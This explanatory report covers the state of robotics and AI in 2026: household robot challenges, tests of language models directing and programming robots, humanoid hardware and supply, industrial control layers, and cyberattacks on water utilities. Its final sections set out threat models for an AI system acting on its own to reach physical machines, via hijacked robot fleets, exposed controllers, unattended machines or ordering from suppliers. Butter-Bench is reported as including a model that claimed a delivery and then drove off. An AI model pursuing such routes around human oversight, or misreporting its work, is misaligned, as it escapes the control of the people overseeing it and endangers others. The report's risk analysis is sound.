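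Physical Intelligence announced in December that it had solved several of the challenges by giving its latest model extra training on each. Its robots turned a sock the right way out, unlocked a door with a key, peeled an orange, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. Holson writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots completed nearly all the challenges within three months, 15 months sooner than he had expected. In April 2026 a Chinese company said it had beaten Physical Intelligence's times by 25 to 35% on the orange, the key and the sock, and had peeled the orange without a tool (GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026)).

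These robots used fairly simple grippers, so better control was enough for them to do tasks that an expert had considered very hard. But a company can win a medal with one successful attempt after training on that exact task. This is a much easier test than Figure's, where the robots had to repeat the work in 30 different homes.

Holson's harder set of tasks, which no company has yet completed, starts with eggs. A robot wins bronze by catching one thrown from at least three feet away, and silver by cooking one sunny side up and putting it on a plate. Holson notes that none of the earlier tasks required fast reactions. An egg tossed gently over that distance is in the air for about half a second, less than a third of the time covered by one DreamZero chunk. To catch it, the robot would need much shorter chunks or a fast onboard policy that can correct the hand's path while the egg is moving.

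### Language models that direct robots

Because the planner and the policy are separate, researchers can test a general language model as a planner on a robot so simple that it needs no policy. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues did this in *Butter-Bench* (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real workplaces. Their robot had wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, much like a robot vacuum cleaner. The model could command it to drive a certain distance, turn, take a photo, go to a point on a map or send someone a message.

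The job was to deliver butter in an office. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people who did not know the building or the tasks in advance used a web page to steer the same robot with the same commands.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
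| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each model made 30 attempts and succeeded in 12, 11 or 9 of them, so the order of the models means little. The gap between the models and the people is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the successes were lucky. In the task with short stages, models kept choosing points on a straight line through walls, and the failed attempts sometimes happened to move the robot around the corner.

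Many failures had nothing to do with motor skill. One model said it had delivered the butter, then drove off six seconds later, before anyone could take it. Another turned too far while trying to photograph the bags, lost track of where it was and gave up. The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the model it had wheels. After that, models tried to avoid stairs, but one drove over the edge when it moved closer to photograph them.

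Google's version of Gemini for robots averaged 27%, less than the ordinary model. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for robotics did not improve this type of practical intelligence, but the two models differed by only four successes in 30. They tested models from 2025, and apparently nobody has published a rerun with newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a planner can do at the end of 2026.

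### Language models that program robots

A language model can also write the robot's software instead of choosing each action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in August 2025 with eight employees who were not robotics experts. It divided them at random into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot that had to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

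In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, because online instructions were contradictory and sometimes wrong. The other team needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude once told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, and the robot nearly hit the other team, whose table was less than five metres away. The program had no sensor check that could have stopped the robot.

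Anthropic reran most of the tasks in 2026 without the human teams. In the first experiment, Opus 4.1, the Claude model of the time, could not connect to the robot without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the later Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 took a similar time in each of three trials and wrote about a tenth as much code as the earlier team with Claude. A researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task.

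The model still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and pushed, but did not control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a hand controller managed this after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting the next push. One researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably write one too, with more time and better supporting software.

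Opus 4.7 used the manufacturer's built-in walking controls, so it did not have to work out how to move each leg. The result is therefore evidence about using existing machines, not about training new policies for them. Using existing machines may be the more useful skill for much industrial equipment. Much of the cost of a factory installation is separate from the robot itself, and part of it goes to engineers who connect sensors and write and test programs. If a model can do this work in minutes, factories could afford to automate jobs that change too often to justify weeks of programming, although people would still have to build the grippers and parts feeders.

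## Robot bodies: hands, durability, cost and supply

Even an excellent AI controller can do only what the robot's body allows. An arm bolted to a factory floor and a humanoid that carries its own battery have very different limits.

### Arms, wheels and legs

To hold a 10 kg part 60 cm from its shoulder, a robot needs a torque of

10 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.6 m ≈ 59 newton-metres,

plus whatever it takes to hold up the arm itself. An industrial arm can use large motors for this, because the floor carries their weight and the grid powers them. In a humanoid, larger motors need a larger battery, and the legs have to carry both.

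The figures below are typical or come from the makers, and the prices leave out installation.

| Body | Load | Precision | Running time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Under 1 kg to 2,300 kg | Often under 0.1 mm | Continuous | Roughly $25,000 to over $100,000 |
| Wheeled robot with an arm (Hello Robot's Stretch 3) | About 2 kg | Millimetres to centimetres | 2 to 5 hours | About $25,000 |
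| Four-legged robot (Boston Dynamics' Spot) | 14 kg on its back | Centimetres when walking | About 90 minutes | About $75,000 at launch in 2020, without an arm |
| Small humanoid (Unitree's G1) | About 2 kg per arm | Not published | About 2 hours | $13,500 |
| Household humanoid (1X's NEO) | Carries about 25 kg | Not published | About 4 hours | $20,000 |

An industrial arm's precision is how closely it returns to a position an engineer has taught it. A mobile robot first has to find the part with its cameras, so errors in vision add to errors in movement. The basic G1 has no working fingers, which helps explain its low price.

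Legs are useful on stairs and rough ground, but most factories have flat floors. A wheeled robot stays upright when its power fails, while a two-legged one may fall on someone. BMW is testing a wheeled robot at its Leipzig plant, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The robot, AEON, is made by the Swedish company Hexagon and has a human-like upper body and exchangeable grippers. General Motors is trying arms and hands without legs. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

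### Brooks's case for touch

Hands are a harder problem than legs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that current training methods leave out most of what makes human hands skilful. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now works at one that sells wheeled warehouse robots.

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect force. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

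Brooks argues that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images largely by themselves, but from data that engineers had already put into a suitable form. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has developed an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch. Companies that train humanoids on videos of people therefore collect the motion without the force, because a gentle grip on a jar looks much the same on video as a hard one.

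Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most policies map the latest sensor readings directly to a movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Part of this argument now looks weaker. Brooks cited Holson's household challenges as tasks that show how far robot hands lag behind people's, but within months robots with simple grippers had completed most of them. Some newer hands also have a sense of touch. The Sharpa Wave has 22 independent movements and over 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip, which can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram (Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*). A human fingertip has roughly the same number of touch receptors. But a controller still has to learn what the sensor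 readings mean, and the many videos that companies collect for training don't contain any.

### Numb fingers and split hooks

The match experiment can also count against Brooks's argument, because the woman still lit the match. People with numb fingertips grip harder and fumble quick movements, but they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight.

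Many people who have lost an arm use a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that open and close when the wearer pulls a cable with the shoulder. They farm, weld and do construction work with it. The fingers have no joints or skin, so those jobs do not require a human-like hand.

The people in these examples still have some sense of touch. The woman could feel with the rest of her hand, and someone with a split hook can feel the tension in the cable. Both also have a human brain, and today's robots have no controller that capable. The examples show that a very capable controller could do a lot with crude hands, though often slowly. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would have to be very cheap to compete with a worker.

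Companies can also change the task so that the robot needs less dexterity. Brooks notes that suppliers have developed soft shipping packages together with the suction cups that lift them. Schunk, a German company, sells more than 1,000 types of gripper with two parallel fingers. A factory can mount a screwdriver directly on a robot arm instead of using a robot hand to hold it, and the driver can detect a crossed thread from the torque. Designers can add pins that guide two parts into line, so the robot doesn't need to feel when they fit.

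This only partly answers Brooks, because he disputes the claim that humanoids can take over existing jobs without changes to the workplace. A company that has to redesign its products and workstations loses much of that advantage and may find an ordinary robot arm cheaper.

### Cables, blind repairs and force

Neither reply works well for some jobs, such as assembling wire harnesses, the branching bundles of cables and connectors inside cars and machines. Machines cut the wires, strip their ends and attach the terminals, but people still lay most of the cables along their routes. A cable changes shape whenever someone moves it, and pulling one branch can shift the others. Laboratory robots have only begun to route single wires into clamps.

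Repairs inside cabinets and behind pipes are probably harder still. A technician may reach around a flange, find a connector by touch and feel it click into place. A person with numb fingers can usually look instead, but here the connector is hidden. A camera on a robot's wrist might not fit, and the robot's hand would block its view. Designers can avoid the problem in new equipment by making the whole module slide out, but power stations and factories will keep their old equipment for decades.

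Loosening a seized bolt takes force as well as a sense of touch. A free-standing robot that pulls hard on a wrench may tip over, as a person would. It could clamp itself to the machine first, if there is room and something solid to hold.

Maintenance includes all three of these difficulties, and it is the work that factories, fabs and data centres have found hardest to automate.

### What humanoids have done in car plants

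The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the Figure 02 robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts.

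Each cycle involved three parts and had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot had to place parts to within 5 mm. Figure aimed for more than 99% of cycles to succeed, with no human interventions during a shift. A ten-hour shift contains about 430 cycles, so even a 99% success rate would allow about four failures, each of which might need a person to intervene.

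Figure did not publish how well the robots met these goals, as Assembly Magazine points out. The totals allow a rough check on speed. If the 90,000 parts represent 30,000 cycles, the robots averaged

1,250 × 3,600 / 30,000 = 150 seconds per cycle,

nearly twice the required time. The running hours may include tests and waiting for the line, so this does not prove that the robots were too slow. It does mean that they loaded little more than half the parts that 1,250 hours at full speed would have allowed.

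The robots also walked about 200 miles, or roughly 11 metres per cycle. A wheeled robot could have covered that distance on a factory floor.

In 2026 the newer Figure 03 began a harder job at Spartanburg. It takes mixed parts out of containers and puts them in the slots of a trolley, in the order assembly workers will need them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) explains that parts shift and turn in transit, so a fixed series of movements would not work. The robot also has to step sideways as it reaches, and to pull a heavy cart. An automatic vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly line, where people fit the parts (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, 2026).

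Figure has not published a success rate or speed for this job. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told The New York Times in August that the robots were "still slower than humans", though improving quickly, Carscoops reports. BMW has not given a target for how many robots it might use. Figure 03 works four to five hours on a charge, and a second robot takes over while it recharges (Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*), so a workstation that runs continuously needs two robots.

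Mercedes is testing humanoids from the American company Apptronik on similar work, and Hyundai plans to have Boston Dynamics' robots sort parts for its assembly workers. In all these jobs, the robots move parts to where a person or another machine will use them. Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at MIT, told the Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can often do repetitive work for less. That criticism applies more to the sheet-metal job than to the sorting job, where the variety of parts makes fixed automation difficult.

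### How long joints and hands last

There is little evidence on durability. The 1,250 hours at BMW equal about seven weeks of continuous running, and may be spread over several robots. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. The forearm, which failed most often, packed three directions of movement into a small space that was hard to cool, along with moving cables and a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist motors. In Figure 03, the company removed the board and those cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

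Many robot joints contain strain-wave gears, which give a small motor enough torque to move a limb. Their makers often rate them at 7,000 to 10,000 hours, meaning that about 10% will have failed by then at the rated load and speed. A common formula adjusts the rating for other conditions:

*L* = *L*₀ (*T*₀/*T*)³ (*n*₀/*n*),

where *L*₀ is the rated life, *T*₀ and *n*₀ are the rated torque and speed, and *T* and *n* are the actual ones. Halving the load multiplies the life by eight. A robot with 20 such gears, all working at their rating, would have a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of reaching the rated life without a gear failure. Most joints carry less than their rated load for much of the time, so many robots should do better. But falls and hard footsteps can damage gears in ways that the formula leaves out.

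A humanoid robot's hands can have more actuators than the rest of its body, and smaller ones. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest pair of hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If each hand actuator ran for 10,000 hours on average before failing, one of the 50 would fail about every 200 hours, or eight days of continuous work. A gripper with one such motor would run for over a year on average. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. For unattended work, a simple gripper may therefore be better than a human-like hand, even where the hand could do more.

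Durability also affects what the work costs. If a robot costs *P*, lasts *L* hours and works at a fraction *s* of human speed, the body costs *P*/(*Ls*) for each hour of human work it replaces. The table assumes half of human speed. Its last price is the average for full-size humanoids sold by the Chinese company UBTech in the first half of 2026, which is revenue of $87.6 million divided by 921 robots (KrASIA, *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026*, 2026). That revenue includes some services.

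| Price | Lasts 1,250 hours | Lasts 5,000 hours | Lasts 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,500 (G1) | $22 an hour | $5.40 | $1.40 |
| $20,000 (NEO) | $32 | $8 | $2 |
| $95,000 (UBTech average) | $152 | $38 | $9.50 |

Repairs, electricity and human supervision would add to these costs. An expensive humanoid that wears out after 5,000 hours would probably cost more than a factory worker in many countries, while one that lasts 20,000 hours could cost much less. No published trial has come close to 5,000 hours.

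### Capacity, orders and deliveries

Humanoid makers often announce how many robots a plant could build or how many customers have ordered. Deliveries are usually much lower.

| Company | Stated capacity | Sold or shipped |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | Not given | 8,400 to 9,700 in the first half of 2026 |
| Unitree (China) | Not given | Over 5,500 in 2025, and 5,900 to over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 |
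| UBTech (China) | 10,000 a year at one plant | 1,079 full-size robots in 2025, and 921 in the first half of 2026 |
| Figure (US) | 12,000 a year | Not given |

The ranges come from two counts of humanoid robot shipments. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The research firm Counterpoint counts more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). Their forecasts for the whole year are about 60,000 and over 50,000, respectively. To reach 60,000, makers would have to ship more than twice as many robots in the second half as in the first.

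The companies also disagree about who leads. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) puts Unitree first in the world in 2025, while The Standard reports that AgiBot "remained" the top seller in 2026. UBTech claims first place in 2025 for full-size humanoids, which it defines as robots taller than 160 cm that are neither toys nor remote-controlled (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026)).

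UBTech's total depends even more on what counts as a humanoid. The company sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, which would put it far ahead of AgiBot, yet Counterpoint ranks it fourth. UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists revenue of only 32.7 million yuan from its other humanoids. If these make up the rest of the total, their average price was about 2,150 yuan ($320), so they must be mostly small educational and consumer robots.

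Orders are even weaker evidence. UBTech had more than 13,361 orders for its lifelike U1 companion robots on launch day, with prices starting at 119,800 yuan, or about $18,000 (UBTECH (2026)). Customers can cancel orders, and keeping someone company is a different job from loading parts.

More than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial use, according to TechNode, up from about 50% a year earlier. Commercial use can include greeting visitors and giving tours, so the share doing physical work in place of people is probably lower. Some robots do work in production, such as AgiBot's G2 robots on an electronics line run by the Chinese manufacturer Longcheer, according to AGIBOT (2026). Sales figures reveal little about how many robots do such work. For example, UBTech's accounts list 96% of full-size humanoid revenue under "other sector-tailored" products, which doesn't separate factories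 from other customers.

### UBTech's Liuzhou plant

UBTech opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. It can build 10,000 robots a year, and one leaves the line every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, which is consistent with a plant running one shift a day. Running around the clock could in principle produce over 50,000 a year. Demand limits output more than capacity does, since UBTech sold full-size humanoids at an annual rate of fewer than 2,000 in the first half of 2026.

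The company says robots are building robots at the plant. Its wheeled Cruzr robots work alongside human operators, unstacking, loading and carrying containers of parts. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that final assembly uses collaborative arms, rotating workbenches and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator carries the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place, so people almost certainly do some of the assembly.

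Each finished robot then undergoes more than four hours of tests. A robot arrives every ten minutes, so at least 24 have to be under test at any time. After a visual inspection from all sides, driverless vehicles and forklifts take the robots to an automatic store with room for 112, or just under 19 hours of production at full speed.

UBTech has not said how many people work at the plant, who connects the cables inside the robots, or who repairs those that fail the tests. The humanoids mostly deliver parts, which driverless carts and industrial arms already do in other factories. The plant shows that UBTech can use its own products in production, but not that humanoids can assemble a humanoid. The parts also come from suppliers whose factories employ human workers.

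### Scarce components

McKinsey estimates that a humanoid's parts currently cost between $30,000 and $150,000, and that actuators make up 40 to 60% of that. The G1 and NEO sell for less than $30,000. The G1 is small and basic, and NEO is built for light household work, so McKinsey's figures probably describe stronger machines. Some companies may also be selling early robots at a loss.

Motors, batteries, cameras and power electronics are easier to obtain than other robot parts because electric car makers already buy them in huge numbers. McKinsey expects shortages in parts that few other industries need on that scale.

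**Strain-wave gears** provide a large speed reduction in a small space. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The teeth need very fine tolerances, and the cup has to survive millions of bends. Only a few companies make good strain-wave gears, and they take a long time to add and approve new production lines.

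**Planetary roller screws** turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull, for example to straighten a leg. McKinsey considers the risk of a shortage even greater for these screws, because few companies make them and there are few substitutes.

**Rare-earth magnets** let a small motor produce a large torque. China does about 90% of the world's magnet processing and refining, and its export licensing has disrupted supply. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus.

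**Force and touch sensors** benefit least from other industries. A six-axis sensor in the wrist measures pushes and twists in every direction. Its makers have to calibrate it very precisely, and they have only partly automated that process. Fingertip touch sensors come mostly from start-ups and research groups and have no standard design.

Robots stay expensive while few are made, but suppliers hesitate to build production lines for small orders. Figure has responded by making most of its robot itself, including the motors, actuators and sensors. It told Automotive Logistics that it expects to raise capacity from 12,000 to 100,000 robots a year within four years, which would require 3 million actuators. Figure would still have to buy the more complex parts from outside suppliers, who would have to expand at the same pace.

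## Which machines an AI system can reach

An AI system can use a robot only if it can send the robot commands. The same applies to the pumps, furnaces and machine tools already in use, which far outnumber robots. Most of these machines receive their commands through several layers of software.

### From an order to a moving valve

Suppose a supermarket orders 10,000 litres of milk from a dairy. The order goes into the dairy's business software, which handles sales, stock and invoices. Scheduling software assigns the job to a pasteurising line for Thursday morning. A supervisory system sends the line its set points, including a milk temperature of 74 °C, and shows operators how the line is running. A programmable logic controller then compares the measured temperature with the set point and adjusts a hot-water valve. A fab's production software similarly sends a recipe to a tool.

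Engineers often describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 to 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies.

| Level | Equipment | Task in the dairy | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Record the order | Language models and agents that help with business processes |
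| 3 | Site-wide production systems | Assign the job to a line | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens | Set 74 °C | Spotting early signs of faults |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers | Adjust the valve | Small models that detect anomalies |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Measure the milk, move the valve | Source of training data |

Language models therefore work mostly at the top, often with data copied from the plant. To run the pasteuriser, a model there would need permission and a connection to the line. It would not need to be fast, because the logic controller makes the rapid corrections.

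Many companies restrict that connection. NIST recommends separate logins for business and plant networks and suggests gateways that pass data in only one direction, so that an office computer can read the milk temperature but not change it. Many controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to their programs until someone turns it. But plants have become less isolated as companies have added remote access and adopted ordinary computers and networks.

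### Safety interlocks

An interlock is a device that prevents or stops an action when some condition is not met. In the pasteuriser, a separate thermometer checks the milk after heating. If the milk is below 72 °C, a valve sends it back to be reheated, whatever the schedule or the set point. US inspectors seal these controls so that the dairy cannot alter them unnoticed.

Hazardous chemical plants often have a safety system with its own sensors, controller and valves. Some protection is purely mechanical. For example, a spring holds a pressure relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes the spring, so no software command can keep the valve closed.

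An interlock limits an AI model just as it limits a human operator or a fixed program. If a model set the pasteuriser to 60 °C, the interlock would keep the underheated milk out of the cartons, but the dairy would have no milk to sell. Interlocks also cover only dangers that engineers foresaw. None would trip if the model filled every carton with the wrong kind of milk. And some are less independent than a relief valve, because they run on computers connected to the plant's network. NIST lists interference with safety systems among the incidents that could endanger lives.

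### Ordering objects and experiments

An AI system with permission to spend money may not need to control a factory, because it could order parts from an online machine shop. A customer uploads a drawing of, say, a bracket and chooses a material such as aluminium. Software checks that a cutter can reach every surface and quotes a price. Once the customer pays, a programmer plans the cuts, a machinist clamps the metal in place, and the machine makes the bracket. Someone inspects and packs it, and a courier delivers it.

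An AI model that can use a web browser can order from a machine shop as easily as a person can. The shop does not have to be automated, because its workers do whatever its machines cannot. An AI model can therefore have authorised use of almost any machine whose owner sells what it makes, including machines that need an attendant all day. The main limits are money and what suppliers are willing to make. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, check both the customer and the requested sequence.

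A cloud laboratory sells experiments in much the same way, but robots do more of the work between the order and the result.

### GPT-5 directs a laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI's GPT-5 directed experiments at a cloud laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 had to find a cheap mixture of bacterial extract, DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so its brightness shows how much a mixture has produced.

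GPT-5 wrote each design as a data file for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. The laboratory tested 78 mixtures on each plate, four times each, alongside controls. Software rejected any design that the laboratory could not carry out, such as one that called for an unavailable ingredient. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail this check.

Ginkgo's software turned each accepted file into instructions for the machines. Robot arms and a track moved the plate between carts that each held one instrument. Dispensers filled the wells, an incubator kept the plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and a plate reader measured the glow. The results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next round.

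The laboratory ran 480 plates and tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the whole campaign. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another of GPT-5's mixtures produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier record holder.

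It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record, but Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The result may not carry over fully to other products. One of the new mixtures, tested on 12 other proteins, made six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

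People still did a good deal of the work:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols.
- They grew the bacteria, made the extract, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines.
- When GPT-5 noted that repeats of the same mixture gave very different results, they diluted some ingredients and reformulated others that were forming solids.
- They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, although no supplier sold most of the enzymes on its list.
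- They ordered the DNA in bulk from an outside company, Genewiz, so the laboratory itself depended on contract manufacturing.

Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental design flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. The checking software partly explains this low error rate, and GPT-5 had a fairly narrow job, since it filled in plate designs and did not program the robots. Newer models could probably write many of the protocols too, given how quickly Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a four-legged robot in Anthropic's test. Someone would still have to prepare and load the ingredients.

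### Controllers exposed to the internet

Some owners connect industrial controllers to the internet so that staff can check a distant pump or well without driving there, but outsiders can sometimes reach the same equipment. *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity in July 2026 against more than 100 exposed systems at US water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that attackers targeted over 30 water systems in a week in Minnesota alone.

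These official figures count only targets. The best available estimates of all the equipment that outsiders could reach come from security companies. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 internet hosts running industrial control services worldwide in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. Over 40,000 of the hosts were in the United States.

The number of hosts found online is only a rough guide to the number of controllers. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) estimates that the 2,945 US hosts Censys found for one brand of equipment represent only 1,600 to 2,100 separate installations, because one site may have several hosts. Over a third of the brand's hosts worldwide were modems, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to study attackers. But much of the equipment is online only some of the time, so a count on a single day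 misses a lot of it. Even if a device is reachable, an outsider may not be able to control it, and it may not control anything important.

The July attacks nevertheless had physical effects. CISA (2026) reported in a bulletin that attackers locked operators out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also reports flooding and loss of water pressure. In Braham, Minnesota, the attack briefly shut down the well and the treatment plant, according to Cheek. CISA said in August that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which fits its bulletin only if local stoppages do not count as significant.

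The harm to a utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual control. A plant that has removed its operators loses some of this protection.

Earlier in July, CISA (2026) had warned in a press release that Iran-affiliated attackers were disrupting controllers in several sectors, including energy, and causing financial losses. None of these alerts mentions AI. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in older infrastructure "at scale".

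### RAND's warning about robots

Water utilities set up their controllers in different ways, but robots of the same model usually run the same software and get updates from the same manufacturer. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The attacker it describes could be a state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own.

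Their worst cases depend on artificial general intelligence, which they treat as a future possibility, and on robots that combine high mobility, the dexterity to handle objects, and enough onboard computing to run such an AI. Few of today's robots have all three. Amazon's warehouse robots can do little except lift shelves, most industrial arms cannot leave their workstations, and humanoids are still rare. Less severe attacks don't require all of these capabilities. A hijacked car, for example, can block a road or cause a crash without being able to handle objects.

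Onboard computing may matter less than the paper suggests, because Physical Intelligence already controls customers' robots from a data centre. An attacker could in principle do the same, but the owner could stop the robots by cutting their network connection. That would not work on a robot that runs the AI on its own computer.

Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. Manufacturers should first design robots to be physically safe, then secure them against tampering, and governments should add liability rules, standards and some bans. The paper favours specialised robots with only the hardware that their job requires, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Other options include:

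- limits on speed, range of motion and force
- software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations
- an encrypted link through which authorised people can take control, and a way to shut the robot down remotely
- a ban on general AI in the controllers of mobile robots
- a ban on weapons on civilian robots.

The paper concedes that these measures have drawbacks. The abilities that make a humanoid worth buying would also make it dangerous if hijacked, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Some of the measures also have gaps. An authorised charging station would install a malicious update if the attacker had already compromised the manufacturer, and a receiver for shutdown commands would give attackers another target. The ban on general AI would conflict with how the industry is developing, since many robots already use general-purpose models as planners.

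### Disruption is easier than production

In the July attacks, the intruders stopped equipment or cut it off from its operators. None of the official accounts describes an intruder running a plant to make something, which is much harder.

To stop the dairy's pasteuriser, an intruder needs only one sufficiently wrong setting. The interlock may even help, because it halts production whenever the milk is too cold. To produce milk, every important setting has to be right at once. Suppose there are 50 of them, and an outsider has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is

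0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%,

so the outsider would fail to make milk 92% of the time without even trying to cause trouble. Lasting damage is harder to cause than a stoppage, since the intruder would have to understand the particular equipment and get past its interlocks.

Some of the missing knowledge is specific to the site. The same model of controller may run a milk pump in one plant and a conveyor in another, and only the site's wiring and programs show which. An AI model could learn much of this from drawings, manuals and sensor records, probably faster than a human intruder could. But it could learn some of it only by trying things and measuring what happens. GPT-5 needed 480 plates and six months to improve one recipe, even with laboratory staff helping it and returning every result.

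Production also uses up **materials**. The dairy needs cartons, cleaning chemicals and tankers of raw milk. An intruder that controls a valve would still have to order these through the business systems, arrange for someone to unload them, and get the finished product out of the building.

An intruder can cause a stoppage within seconds, but making something useful may take days or weeks. During that time, staff may notice missing stock or strange products, and they can disconnect the controller or take over by hand. The intruder's best opportunity would be a machine that people have already set up to run unattended overnight, such as the milling machine with its full rack of blanks.

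An AI system trying to make something would usually do better to order it from a supplier than to break into a factory. The supplier already has the knowledge, materials and workers, and may not know or care that the customer is an AI system. But ordering works only while people keep the supplier running.

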